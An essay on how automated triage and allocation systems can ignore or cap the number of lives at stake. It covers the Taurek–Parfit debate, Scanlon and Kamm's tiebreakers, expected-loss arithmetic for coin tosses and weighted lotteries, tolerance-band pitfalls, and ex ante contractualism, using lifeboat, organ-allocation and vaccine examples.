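# When automated triage and allocation systems ignore or cap the number of lives at stake

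## How an allocation system can ignore the numbers

Allocation systems are the protocols and computer programs that decide who gets help when there isn't enough for everyone. Hospitals use them to rank patients for organs and intensive care beds, emergency services use them to sort casualties and send ambulances, and relief agencies use them to divide up food and repair crews. A driverless car's software does a related job in the rare case where every possible manoeuvre endangers somebody. Some allocation systems are numbers-insensitive, meaning that the number of people affected has no influence on the choice, or stops having any past a certain point. As a result, they may not help as many people as possible, which most people would probably expect them to do. A designer may make a system numbers-insensitive on purpose, for moral reasons that philosophers have argued over for half a century,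 but it can also happen unintentionally.

### One person or five

Suppose a program dispatches the only lifeboat on a stretch of coast. One person is on a northern sandbank and five are on a southern one. The tide will cover both banks, and the boat has time to reach only one. Anyone left behind will drown.

The puzzle comes from moral philosophy. *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977) borrows a version of it from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which someone owns a small supply of a drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each.

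Each of the six people on the sandbanks has a claim on the boat, meaning a moral demand for help whose strength depends on what that person stands to lose. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) sets out a more exact definition by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in which a claim is stronger the more the help would improve the person's life and the worse off the person is to begin with. All six face death, so their claims are equally strong if we leave aside differences such as age.

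Aggregation means adding up the claims of different people, so that many can outweigh one. Here five claims outweigh one, and the boat goes south. Under anti-aggregation, one may compare claims only person against person, and the strongest claim wins however many people hold weaker ones. But the person in the north ties with each of the five, so the program needs a way to break ties. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people in the south. Other philosophers use the numbers to break the tie. A 2025 workshop text from the University of Manchester credits Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon with early work on forming and breaking ties between individual claims. Roughly, the northern claim balances one of the southern claims, and the four left over break the tie.

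Taurek's argument for flipping a coin rests on a doubt that five deaths are worse than one. If the five drown, that is worse for each of them, and if the one drowns, that is worse for the one, but nobody suffers a loss five times as large. Taurek agrees that objects add up, so someone who can carry either five equally prized objects or one out of a fire should carry out the five. He thinks people are different because what matters about a death is what it means to the person who dies.

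Taurek also argues from ownership. If the drug belonged to the one patient, whom Taurek calls David, David would do no wrong by taking it, and the five would have no right to it. Taurek then holds that a third party may make any choice on David's behalf that David may make for himself, unless the third party has a special obligation to the others. His examples of special obligations include a contract and an army doctor's duty to the soldiers for whom the drug is meant. This exception matters for allocation systems because a public lifeboat service, for example, is arguably closer to the army doctor than to a stranger with a private supply of medicine.

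Chappell (2025) argues in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* that five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, other things equal, because separate people have independent value. If that is right, flipping a coin between saving one person and saving five, rather than counting lives, slights people, since four of the five add nothing to the case for rescuing the group.

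Refusing to add up people's losses looks more attractive when the stakes are unequal. Tomlin contrasts saving one person from death with saving a larger number from a mild headache. If headaches add up without limit, enough of them outweigh the death. Anti-aggregation is meant to prevent this by protecting a person who has everything to lose from a crowd whose members each have very little to lose. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) raises the graver worry that utilitarianism, as a theory that adds up the good, does not forbid using innocent people as mere means. Tomlin separates that issue from the question of whom to rescue. Someone can think we ought to save the larger group and still hold that nobody may kill a person to do it.

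Many people want to add up claims in some cases and not in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgments: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, and that we should save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Limited aggregation tries to accommodate both by adding up only claims that are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. Mann (2026), in a thesis defending the view, gives a headache as the clear case of a claim too weak to count against a premature death, however many people have one. On the sandbanks all the claims are equally strong, so all of them count and the boat goes south.

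A programmer who tried to write this rule down would run into an ambiguity that Tomlin noticed. Suppose one group is a single dying person and the other is ten people facing severe impairment, and that ten severe impairments outweigh one death. Suppose also that mild impairment is close enough to severe impairment to count against it, but too slight to count against death. Ten people facing mild impairment then join each group. If a claim has to be close to the strongest claim on the *other* side, the ten who join the dying person count and the ten who join the severely impaired do not, although one would expect the additions to cancel. If every claim is instead measured against the strongest one in the whole situation, neither set of ten counts in this case, though Tomlin argues that this reading has unwelcome results elsewhere.

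### By principle, by construction, by default

A system is numbers-insensitive by principle when its designers chose a rule that does not add claims, or that draws lots, because they thought this was the right way to treat people. The pure case would be a lifeboat program that flips Taurek's coin. Over many such calls it would save three people on average, while a program that always went to the larger group would save five. The closest proposal in the literature on algorithms is Jain, Creel and Wilson's *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024). They borrow from the philosopher John Broome the idea that a claim still counts when somebody else's is slightly stronger. If two people with equal claims on a kidney should have equal chances, it would be odd for one of them to lose all chance as soon as the other's claim became slightly stronger. So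 they want a lottery in which everyone with a claim has some chance and stronger claims have a better one. Separately, they argue that the predictions behind a ranking are uncertain, and that a fixed ranking repeats its mistakes about the same people every time.

More often nobody has taken a position on aggregation, and the system ignores numbers because of how it was built. The program scores each patient using only that patient's data, and staff work down the list. Segal's *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* gives examples from ordinary medicine. Liver allocation scores cirrhosis patients by their estimated risk of dying within three months and puts the sickest first. Kidney allocation favours those who have waited longest. Emergency departments take urgent cases first and everyone else in order of arrival. None of these rules takes into account how many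 other people are waiting or how much care is left. A lifeboat program built the same way would give six people on two sandbanks the same danger score, and the choice between the sandbanks would then depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the calls came in.

If every patient needs exactly one unit of a scarce resource, scoring patients individually doesn't change how many are treated, since ten livers go to ten people in any order. But it can reduce that number when one person's treatment uses units that could have treated several others. This happens in organ transplantation in the United States, where a computer produces a "match run" for each donated organ, ranking candidates by medical compatibility and policy criteria. According to *Establish Comprehensive Multi-Organ Allocation Policy* (2025), a proposal from OPTN, the network that sets the national rules, the policy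 then in force ranked some people who needed a kidney and another organ above everyone who needed only a kidney. Multi-organ transplants rose from 522 in 2005 to 1,336 in 2024, not counting kidney-pancreas and heart-lung operations.

The public comments on OPTN's *Establish a Comprehensive Multi-Organ Allocation Policy 2025* (2025) include an objection from a regional meeting that the system does not fully account for what happens when one recipient gets several organs that could have benefited several people. The proposal would replace the blanket priority with a fixed order of offers across the different organs. It lists medical urgency, access to transplant and avoiding unused organs as grounds for that order, but not the number of people whom one donor's organs would reach. The parallel with the sandbanks is loose, because the claims are often unequal. Many people who need a kidney can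 survive for years on dialysis, while someone with a failing heart cannot wait.

A system is numbers-insensitive by default when it makes no choice and people get whatever follows from that. It may stop, return a refusal, or hand the decision to a person. Taurek expressly set aside the option of helping nobody, but a programmer has to consider it because software can end up there by following its own rules. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) describes a machine's moral decision as a sequence in which it evaluates the options, filters out the impermissible ones, and picks from what remains. Sometimes no option remains. If the lifeboat program has a rule against any action that leaves a reachable person to drown, going north and going south both break it. The program then needs a fallback, and Baum and Slavkovik mention picking the least objectionable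 option, asking a human, or deferring action. If it defers, all six people drown, and everyone would still drown if there were fifty people on the southern bank.

### Somebody has to decide how to add

Baum and Slavkovik argue more broadly that designers cannot avoid questions of this kind, and that "aggregation" covers several operations. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option into one evaluation. This includes adding across people, as with five lives against one, and weighing unlike goods, such as a child's dignity against historical truth when a platform decides whether to remove a famous war photograph. Choice aggregation turns many people's preferences into one decision, as a vote does. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across the situations that might arise and the moral theories that might be correct, weighting each by its probability.

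Their definition of value aggregation contains a condition that happens to pick out numbers-insensitive rules rather well. If *y* is a morally positive value, adding it must raise the total:

v(x₁, …, xₖ) < v(x₁, …, xₖ, y)

Give each rescued person the value 1 and compare some familiar ways of combining values.

| Way of combining | 1 rescued | 5 rescued | 50 rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 5 | 50 |
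| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest single value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with a ceiling of 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Only the plain sum always meets the condition. The average and the largest value give both sandbanks the same score. The sum with a ceiling scores five people above one, but anyone beyond the tenth adds nothing. Baum and Slavkovik acknowledge that some philosophers, Taurek above all, doubt that one should combine values, so the condition does not refute the case for tossing a coin. It does show that a developer can easily take Taurek's side by accident, because an average is an ordinary way to summarise outcomes and leaves out the number of people.

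Letting the public decide does not help either. Baum and Slavkovik argue that this moves the moral choice somewhere else, since someone must still settle who counts as a stakeholder, how to record their views and which voting rule to apply. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test it on a working system, but it seems hard to reject in the lifeboat case. Even a program that only produces six danger scores needs some rule for choosing one destination from them.

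### Where evidence about the cost comes from

There appears to be no triage, relief or vehicle system in service whose designers, for reasons like Taurek's, refused to add people's claims together, though one may exist that has attracted little notice. Jain and colleagues, who would like to see more randomness, describe the existing tools of algorithmic fairness as almost exclusively deterministic, in that they score people, rank them and take the top of the list. A system that does not add claims is technically possible, since, as Segal points out, one can build an algorithm to serve more or less any rationing rule.

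So to find out how many lives are lost by ignoring the numbers, we have to look at rules that people adopted for other purposes, and compare the number saved with the most that the same resources could have saved. Lotteries are one such rule, and Jain and colleagues cite their use for COVID-19 treatments and for places at schools and medical schools. But they are an imperfect substitute for Taurek's coin toss. Where each patient needs one course of treatment, a hospital treats the same number of people whoever wins the draw, so the lottery ignores differences between patients rather than the size of a group. It loses lives only if the winners stood to gain less than the losers.

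First-come rules can ignore the numbers when the patient at the head of a queue needs as much of a surgeon's time as the five behind put together. This is Taurek's drug case with hours in place of doses. Equal-share rules can lose lives when places of different size get the same share, for example when a town of 5,000 people and a city of 50,000 get two ambulances each. The loss from stop rules, which tell an automated system when to halt or hand over, is probably the hardest to estimate, because one has to work out what would have happened if the system had gone on to make a choice.

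## Choosing between groups of different sizes

If the lifeboat program sends the boat south, its designer should be able to explain why to the person on the northern sandbank. The obvious explanation is that five deaths are worse than one. Otsuka (2006) observes in *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals* that this is surprisingly difficult to support with theory. Attempts to do so produce different rules for a program, and some of those rules lead to more deaths than others.

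### Is it worse if five people die?

Taurek claims that a rescuer without special obligations *may* save either the one or the five. Many readers think he requires a coin toss, a misreading that *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) corrects. Taurek would toss a coin out of equal concern for all six, but he does not call it a duty. On Muñoz's reading, Taurek also agrees that the rescuer must save somebody if doing so requires little sacrifice, and that it would be wrong to save one of the five and let the other four die needlessly.

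A human rescuer can act on a permission, but a program needs an instruction. On Taurek's view, the program may toss a coin, always go north, or go to the larger group. Its designer therefore has to ask whether it is wrong for a program to ignore the larger group.

Taurek imagines that a drug can save either your friend David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who could share it. Many people think you may give the drug to David. But if you had an obligation to give it to the five, liking David would not cancel that obligation, just as it would not cancel a contract to deliver the drug to them. Taurek concludes that there was no such obligation to begin with.

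Taurek has another argument for doubting that five deaths are worse than one. He thinks that anyone who calls an outcome simply worse must prefer the alternative, but that David does nothing shameful in preferring to live while the five die. Taurek also refuses to add up different people's pain. He thinks no member of a crowd could decently ask a stranger to bear a severe pain so that each of them is spared a lesser one, and that the request is no more decent when the crowd is larger.

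Taurek allows that the captain of a public rescue ship may have a duty to go to the larger group, but he bases that duty on a policy that everyone could have accepted before knowing where they would be stranded.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we can reject a step in each of Taurek's arguments. If David owned the drug, he would be allowed to keep it and let the five die because his own life is at stake. It doesn't follow that a bystander may make that choice for him. If it did, a bystander could also save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, which Taurek accepts, or relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony. The argument from friendship fails in a similar way. Perhaps you are allowed to save someone you love because their death would be a terrible loss to you, but a rescuer who loses nothing either way doesn't have that excuse. I think this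 is the most useful of Parfit's replies for allocation systems, because a dispatch program has no life or friends to lose.

Parfit also denies that David's preference is any evidence of which outcome is worse. A person can admit that an outcome is worse and still prefer it without fault, if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them.

Parfit points out that we understand what it means to add up suffering within one life. Someone who has fifty headaches suffers more than someone who has one. If fifty people have one similar headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty, and "more suffering" still means the same thing. Nobody feels the fifty people's total suffering, but the person with fifty headaches doesn't feel them all at once either.

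Taurek presents this refusal to add as a natural extension of a common belief, that we should spare one person a great harm rather than spare many people much smaller ones. Parfit thinks concern for whoever would be worst off explains this belief better. He asks whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Anyone we don't help will end up with both conditions, so the one person would be no worse off than each of the others. If we no longer feel we must help the one, then our original belief came from concern for whoever would be worst off, and that concern gives us no reason to ignore numbers when everyone faces death.

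Parfit grants that tossing a coin has some merit, since it gives the person in the smaller group a chance, but he thinks that the deaths of the others outweigh this. It is bad luck to be the one whose claim loses, but a coin only moves the bad luck to someone else. He concludes that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person, so more people count for more.

### Saving the many without adding

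Scanlon and Kamm wanted to keep the duty to save the larger group without adding up different people's losses. Suppose Alan is on the northern sandbank and Bob and Christine are on the southern one, to use the names from Doggett's (2009) *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*. Scanlon's tiebreaker argument then runs as follows.

1. If only Alan is in danger, the boat must go north, so Alan's need is a reason to go there.
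2. If Bob is in danger too, his equal need offsets Alan's. The boat may go either way.
3. Now Christine joins Bob. A rescuer who still thinks either direction will do is deciding exactly as if Christine were absent. She can object that her life has been given no weight, although Alan's and Bob's were.
4. So her need must count in favour of going south. As the other two needs were level, it breaks the tie.

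Kamm's balancing argument balances each person on one side against one person on the other, and whoever is left over in the larger group helps to decide the matter (Kamm 2005, *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods*, quoted in Doggett). Alan balances Bob, so going south shows Alan no disrespect. Nobody balances Christine, so the boat should go south for her sake, and it can pick up Bob there as well. With fifty people in the south and forty in the north, ten are left over. When claims are exactly equal, both arguments send the boat to the larger group every time, so no extra lives are lost.

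Doggett thinks that the third step of the tiebreaker is wrong. Christine makes a difference on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who goes south has to take her aboard. She doesn't affect where the boat goes, but an extra person can also fail to affect that under a rule of always saving the larger group. If a fourth person, Diane, joins Bob and Christine, a rescuer following that rule goes south just as before, and nobody would say that Diane had been ignored. This seems right to me. Someone who complains on Christine's behalf is already assuming that she ought to affect the boat's direction, which is the point in dispute.

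The best-known objection comes from Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*. *Numbers without aggregation* (Henning 2023) sets it out using a choice between saving Alan and saving both Bob and Christine. If we compare people one at a time, Alan ties with Bob and also with Christine, and nothing breaks either tie. Christine's claim can tip the balance only if we count it together with Bob's, and weighing two people's claims together against one is aggregation.

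One reply is that Alan's and Bob's claims cancel out, leaving no claim on Alan's side to weigh against Christine's. Doggett finds this odd because if the two claims always cancelled, there would be no reason to save anyone when only Alan and Bob were in danger. The claims would therefore have to cancel only when Christine is also in danger, and it is hard to see why her danger should remove the reason to save Bob.

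Another reply is to admit that the reasons for saving Bob and Christine add up. Doggett tests this reply with a case in which Fred and George are both dying and there is medicine for only one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, and the leftover would save Helga's finger. If reasons add up, we must save George, and Fred loses any chance of living because of someone else's finger. Doggett and Kamm both think that we may still save Fred. But then they need to explain why Christine's life should be added to the reasons for saving a group and Helga's finger shouldn't, and Doggett suspects that we call a loss "big enough" only after deciding which group to save. A program can easily end up treating the finger as decisive. If it sorts the options by deaths and then by lesser injuries, it will always choose George over Fred.

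According to Henning, Kamm came to agree that the balancing argument is open to Otsuka's objection. Muñoz lays out a second argument of hers. Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, since it is better for Christine and worse for no one. Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Alan alone. So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan. Muñoz thinks Taurek can deny that saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Alan. Their deaths may be equally serious without being interchangeable, because each is a loss to a different person. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes Scanlon as saying that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory. Zhang derives a duty to save the many without adding up claims, but Muñoz notes that the derivation assumes two deaths are worse than one, which Taurek denies.

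Given these difficulties, a designer might prefer to keep comparing one person against another and accept the consequences. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, shows that this can leave a system unable to choose. In his example, there are three pills for four patients who cannot use their arms or legs. One pill restores both arms to any of the first three patients, and further pills do nothing for them. The fourth patient regains one limb per pill.

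| Allocation | First three patients | Fourth patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | All three regain two limbs | Regains none |
| B | Two regain two limbs | Regains one |
| C | One regains two limbs | Regains two |
| D | None regains any | Regains three |

Moving a pill to the fourth patient always takes two limbs from one person to give one limb to another, so A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than D. But the fourth patient would gain three limbs from D, and nobody else would gain more than two from A, so D is better than A if we may not add up the other three patients' gains. A program that looks for an allocation that no other beats will therefore not find one. Adding up limbs avoids this problem, because the totals for A, B, C and D are 6, 5, 4 and 3. *Don’t Count on Taurek* criticises Otsuka's argument but also offers an improved version, in which Taurek's view still leads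 to inconsistent choices.

### Votes in place of sums

Henning offers a different argument for saving the larger group. The people on the sandbanks have a claim to be rescued and, since their lives depend on the decision, a claim to a say in it. Their claims to rescue conflict because the boat can reach only one bank, but an equal vote can give everyone a say.

Here Henning relies on a theorem about choices between two options, which Kenneth May published in 1952. It shows that majority rule is the only voting method that always gives a result, gives the same result no matter who cast which vote, favors neither option, and breaks a tie in the direction of any single changed vote. If everyone on the sandbanks votes for their own rescue, the boat goes south by five votes to one. Henning denies that this is aggregation, since nobody's claim gains weight from anyone else's and each person has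 the same influence.

On this view, saving more people is only the normal result of a fair procedure. If all six radioed the captain to ask for a coin toss, Henning thinks the captain should toss a coin. When there is no contact, the rescuer has to estimate how people would vote and, without other evidence, assume they would vote for themselves. Henning also applies the idea to patients who need several organs, and sees nothing wrong with admitting them to waiting lists if the people affected had a democratic role in making the rule. That might excuse the American priority for multi-organ candidates, although it is doubtful that a round of public comments gives everyone on a waiting list an equal vote.

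Someone who favors lotteries could accept Henning's starting point and use lottery voting, which draws one ballot at random. If people vote for themselves, this amounts to a weighted lottery. Henning objects that if chances matter, people should be able to vote on the chances too. If eight of nine voters want odds of 90 to 10 and the ninth wants 80 to 20, the ninth can vote for 0 to 100, bring the average to 80 to 20, and so overrule the other eight.

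Both sides of the older dispute appeal to equality. Taurek compares a policy of saving the greater number with one that favours people with high IQs, and thinks neither shows equal concern for everyone. Parfit thinks that equal concern is what makes the numbers count. Muñoz argues that equality cannot decide between them. A voting rule is equal if swapping two voters' names never changes the result. Majority rule meets this condition, but so does a unanimity rule, which gives each voter a veto. Muñoz likens Taurek's view to the unanimity rule, since on that view no group, however large, can outvote one person whose life is at stake.

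The two rules differ in that one extra vote can break a tie under majority rule but not under unanimity. Muñoz calls this property of majority rule "responsiveness" and finds no good argument that equality requires it. A two-thirds majority rule also lacks it, and we don't usually say that such a rule treats voters unequally. Henning includes responsiveness among his conditions because it is plausible. Muñoz agrees that it is plausible, but notes that a defender of Taurek could instead value the power to turn a defeat into a tie. Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will settle whether numbers count.

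Testers commonly check an automated system for unfairness by changing who the patients are and seeing whether the decision changes. A program that tosses a coin to choose between one person and fifty will pass that test, and so will a program that always chooses the fifty. To tell them apart, a tester has to keep one group fixed, add people to the other, and see whether the added people ever affect the choice.

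### What each rule costs

Let the larger group have *n* people and the smaller one *m*. A program that always goes to the larger group saves *n*. A coin toss saves *n* half the time and *m* half the time, which is (*n* + *m*)/2 on average, so the expected loss is

*n* − (*n* + *m*)/2 = (*n* − *m*)/2

In a weighted lottery the larger group wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*) and the smaller with probability *m*/(*n* + *m*). The expected number saved is (*n*² + *m*²)/(*n* + *m*), and the loss is

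*n* − (*n*² + *m*²)/(*n* + *m*) = *m*(*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*)

Because (*n* − *m*)/(*n* + *m*) is always less than one, a weighted lottery loses fewer than *m* lives on average compared with always saving the larger group. The table gives expected survivors.

| Rule | 5 against 1 | 50 against 1 | 1,001 against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the larger group | 5 | 50 | 1,001 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 25.5 | 1,000.5 |
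| Weighted lottery | 4.33 | 49.04 | 1,000.5 |

Compared with always saving the larger group, the coin toss loses more lives on average as the groups become more unequal, approaching half of the larger group. The weighted lottery's average loss, as a share of the larger group, is greatest when the smaller group is about 41% of the larger group's size. With groups of 41 and 100, it loses about 17 lives on average.

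In both lotteries, the expected loss of life is *p*(*n* − *m*), where *p* is the smaller group's chance of winning, so the loss is proportional to that chance. With five against one, the coin gives the person in the north a chance of one in two and loses two lives on average. The weighted lottery gives that person one chance in six and loses two-thirds of a life on average. Whether this loss is justified depends on what a chance is worth to someone who then loses the draw. Scanlon, as Doggett reads him, accepts that a weighted lottery gives everyone's life some weight, but thinks it draws the wrong conclusion from this. On his view, if Christine's danger is a reason to save her, we should act on it without then holding a draw. Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, replies that objections like this do not show the weighted lottery to be unfair.

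The last column suggests a compromise in which a program tosses a coin when the groups are nearly equal and otherwise saves the larger one, though someone would have to define "nearly equal". When the groups have 1,001 and 1,000 people, a coin toss saves half a life fewer on average than always choosing the larger group, but it gives the thousand people in the smaller group an even chance of rescue instead of none. Van Gils discusses this case, which comes from Kamm, in a thesis that considers "mixed solutions" for groups of different sizes. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also denies that we must choose between always saving the greater number and always tossing a coin.

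These figures all assume a lottery between groups, not between patients who each need one machine, as with ventilators. They are also averages, so no single rescue can show which rule a program is using. A boat that goes to one person and leaves five may have been sent by a coin flip, a weighted lottery or a fault. A tester would have to run the same call many times in simulation and count how often the boat goes to the one person. It should go there about half the time under a coin flip and about a sixth of the time under a weighted lottery.

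### Claims that are almost equal

The tiebreaker applies only when there is a tie, as on the sandbanks, where everybody will drown without the boat. But a triage program usually works with estimates, such as how much treatment would raise each patient's chance of survival, and two such estimates are almost never exactly equal.

Suppose that a surgical team can operate on one patient with an estimated gain in survival probability of 0.81, or in the same time on five patients with an estimated gain of 0.80 each. The program helps whoever has the strongest claim and considers group size only to break ties. Since 0.81 is greater than 0.80, it picks the one patient. The expected number of lives saved is 0.81, when it could have been 4. The program would make the same choice if the larger group had five hundred patients. The designer may well have chosen the rule because Scanlon and Kamm had shown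 how to respect numbers without adding up claims, but here the program behaves as though the numbers did not matter.

Suppose all six patients would gain equally and such a program's estimates differ only by independent random errors. Each patient is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the five win five times out of six. The program is in effect running an unintended weighted lottery, which loses two-thirds of a life per decision on average compared with always choosing the five. If instead the five share one estimate, perhaps because the program scores the place and not the person, each group has the highest score half the time. This is equivalent to Taurek's coin toss and loses two lives per decision on average. A real lottery would at least be fair, whereas the program will choose a patient whose records produce a slightly high estimate every time.

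The natural repair is a tolerance band, which treats gains as equal if they differ by less than, say, 0.05. Rounding the scores has a similar effect but moves the problem to the rounding threshold, where 0.849 and 0.851 can fall on different sides. Hart (2023), in *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation*, suggests balancing each harm against the most similar harm on the other side before asking whether the remaining harms matter. In the surgical case, this would match the 0.81 with one of the 0.80s and leave four patients unmatched. With either the tolerance band or Hart's method, the team now operates on the five.

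With more than two groups the band causes trouble of its own.

| Group | Patients | Estimated gain each | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 2 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| C | 4 | 0.82 | 3.28 |

A and B are within 0.05 of each other, so they tie and B wins because it is larger. B and C also tie, and C wins for the same reason. But A and C are 0.08 apart, so they don't tie, and A wins on strength. Each group therefore loses to one of the others. If the program goes down a list and keeps the better of each pair, its choice can depend on the order of the list. In the order A, B, C it chooses C, and in the order B, C, A it chooses A. The team saves 3.28 lives on average or 0.90, depending on who arrived first. A tester can find this fault by shuffling the list and checking whether the choice changes.

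The difficulty comes from ordinary moral views rather than from programming. Otsuka describes twenty-six buttons. The first saves one person from an afternoon of excruciating pain. Each later button saves twice as many people as the one before it, but from a slightly milder pain, and the last saves thirty-four million people from the mildest pain. Someone with ordinary views will prefer each button to the one before it, but will also prefer the first to the last. Otsuka suggests that we may be wrong to treat very small differences in pain as if they hardly mattered.

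Henning proposes a rule that would make the order of the list irrelevant. A claim counts if it is close to the strongest claim or to any other claim that counts. When A, B and C are all waiting, C is close to B and B is close to A, so everybody gets a vote in proportion to their stake, and C wins. If the two patients in group B go elsewhere, C is no longer connected to A, and A wins. Whether the team treats one patient or four therefore depends on two people it would treat in neither case. Henning accepts this because different people are voting each time, and we don't expect different electorates to agree. Henning also accepts that, with enough small steps between them, a lost finger can count against a death.

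Measuring every claim against the strongest one present avoids long chains and gives the same answer whatever order the groups are compared in. A's claim is the strongest, B's is close enough to count, C's isn't, and B wins by two patients to one. But without A's one patient, who isn't treated anyway, C's claim would have counted and its four patients would have been treated instead of B's two.

A plain sum has none of these problems, since 0.90, 1.72 and 3.28 always rank in the same order, whoever else is waiting. But it would let enough tiny gains outweigh a life, which is why people want a band. A designer who keeps the band should at least have the program compare all the groups at once, and should record which claims it left out as too weak, so that someone can see when the choice depended on a difference of a few hundredths.

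## Judging a policy before anyone knows who will be affected

Whoever writes the lifeboat's dispatch program sets the boat's destination long before the tide strands anyone, when none of the six coastal residents knows which sandbank they will be on. Taurek's exception for the captain of a public rescue ship rested on what everyone could have accepted at that stage. Scanlon's contractualism, a moral theory based on acceptable principles, gives a designer a way to work out which policies meet that standard.

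### What nobody could reasonably reject

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* quotes Scanlon's definition of wrongness, which is roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. To test a principle, we compare people's objections to it with their objections to the alternatives. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so millions of football fans who would miss part of a match can't pool their complaints against one person in agony. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) explains that, for Scanlon, you can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. The strongest individual complaint therefore decides, which makes contractualism a form of anti-aggregation.

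Scanlon at first judged principles ex post, by how each person's life turns out under them. Someone killed by a policy then has a complaint with the full weight of death, however unlikely that death was. Ex ante contractualism compares each person's prospects before the policy begins, so the strength of a complaint about death is proportional to the probability of dying.

On the ex post view, a pedestrian who dies in a road accident could reject any principle that permits driving, because death outweighs the inconvenience of going without a car. The same reasoning would rule out nearly every useful activity that carries some risk. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) uses Broome's term for this result, "moral gridlock". On the ex ante view, the pedestrian accepts a tiny chance of dying in return for the benefits of living among drivers, and has little to object to.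 Scanlon has since moved towards the ex ante view.

It also gives a clear answer on the sandbanks. Suppose each of the six is equally likely to be the one in the north. If the boat always goes to the larger group, each has five chances in six of living, or 0.83. A coin toss gives each of them 0.50. Under a weighted lottery, someone lives by being in the south when the boat goes south or in the north when it goes north, so the chance is

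(5/6 × 5/6) + (1/6 × 1/6) = 26/36 ≈ 0.72

Before anyone knows who will be in which group, all six people have a complaint against the coin toss, because it would lower each person's chance of living from five in six to one in two. Nobody has a complaint against always going to the larger group. A designer who refuses to add up claims can therefore still send the boat south to the larger group.

Each of these chances is the expected number of survivors divided by six. So long as everyone faces the same odds, the rule that saves the most people on average also gives each person the best chance of survival. For this reason Fried doubts that the ex ante view is a real alternative to aggregation. It may rest on different reasons, but a designer who followed it would make much the same choices as one who aggregates.

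Judging a policy by each person's prospects can give a different verdict from adding up benefits and harms when some people face worse odds than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, in an example that goes back to work by Rahul Kumar and Elizabeth Ashford. Jeb runs a small risk from falling debris and expects no benefit from air travel, so he has an ex ante complaint, one based on his prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed, even though flying benefits millions. One reply is to judge broad principles instead of single activities, since Jeb also gains from a society in which people may pursue their own aims. But broader principles even out people's odds more, which brings the verdict closer to the one reached by adding up everyone's benefits and harms.

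The same problem arises in public health, where the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox" involves a conflict between saving the people most at risk and saving the greater number. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but that it may be impossible to make it fit them all.

### A million children and a choice of vaccines

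The best-known test of the ex ante view comes from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015). In it, a virus will kill a million young children unless we produce a vaccine, and we can produce only one kind. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) compares Frick's options and scores a child's life at 10 in full health, 8 with one paralysed leg and 0 if the child dies. The exact scores are arbitrary.

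| Vaccine | What happens | Expected deaths | Each child's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise stays healthy | 1,000 | 9.99 |
| 3 | The vaccine fails for 1,000 children whom we can already name and fully protects the rest | 1,000 | 0 for the 1,000, 10 for the others |

Someone who adds up the scores will rank Vaccines 2 and 3 equally, at 9.99 million points each, above Vaccine 1 at 8 million. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better than both, because some children will almost certainly die under either of the others, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick chooses Vaccine 2 over Vaccine 1, but Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3.

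Frick evaluates Vaccine 2 by asking what we would choose for one child alone. A guardian who cared only about that child would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to avoid certain paralysis. The same is true of every child, so we can tell each of them, including those who later die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. We can't say this to the thousand children for whom Vaccine 3 will fail. If we chose it over Vaccine 1, each of them would lose 8 points, while each of the other children would gain only 2.

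The children who would die under Vaccine 3 are identified lives, while those who would die under Vaccine 2 are statistical lives, because nobody can name them in advance. Frick would let a million children lose the use of a leg to save a thousand identified lives, but not to save a thousand statistical ones.

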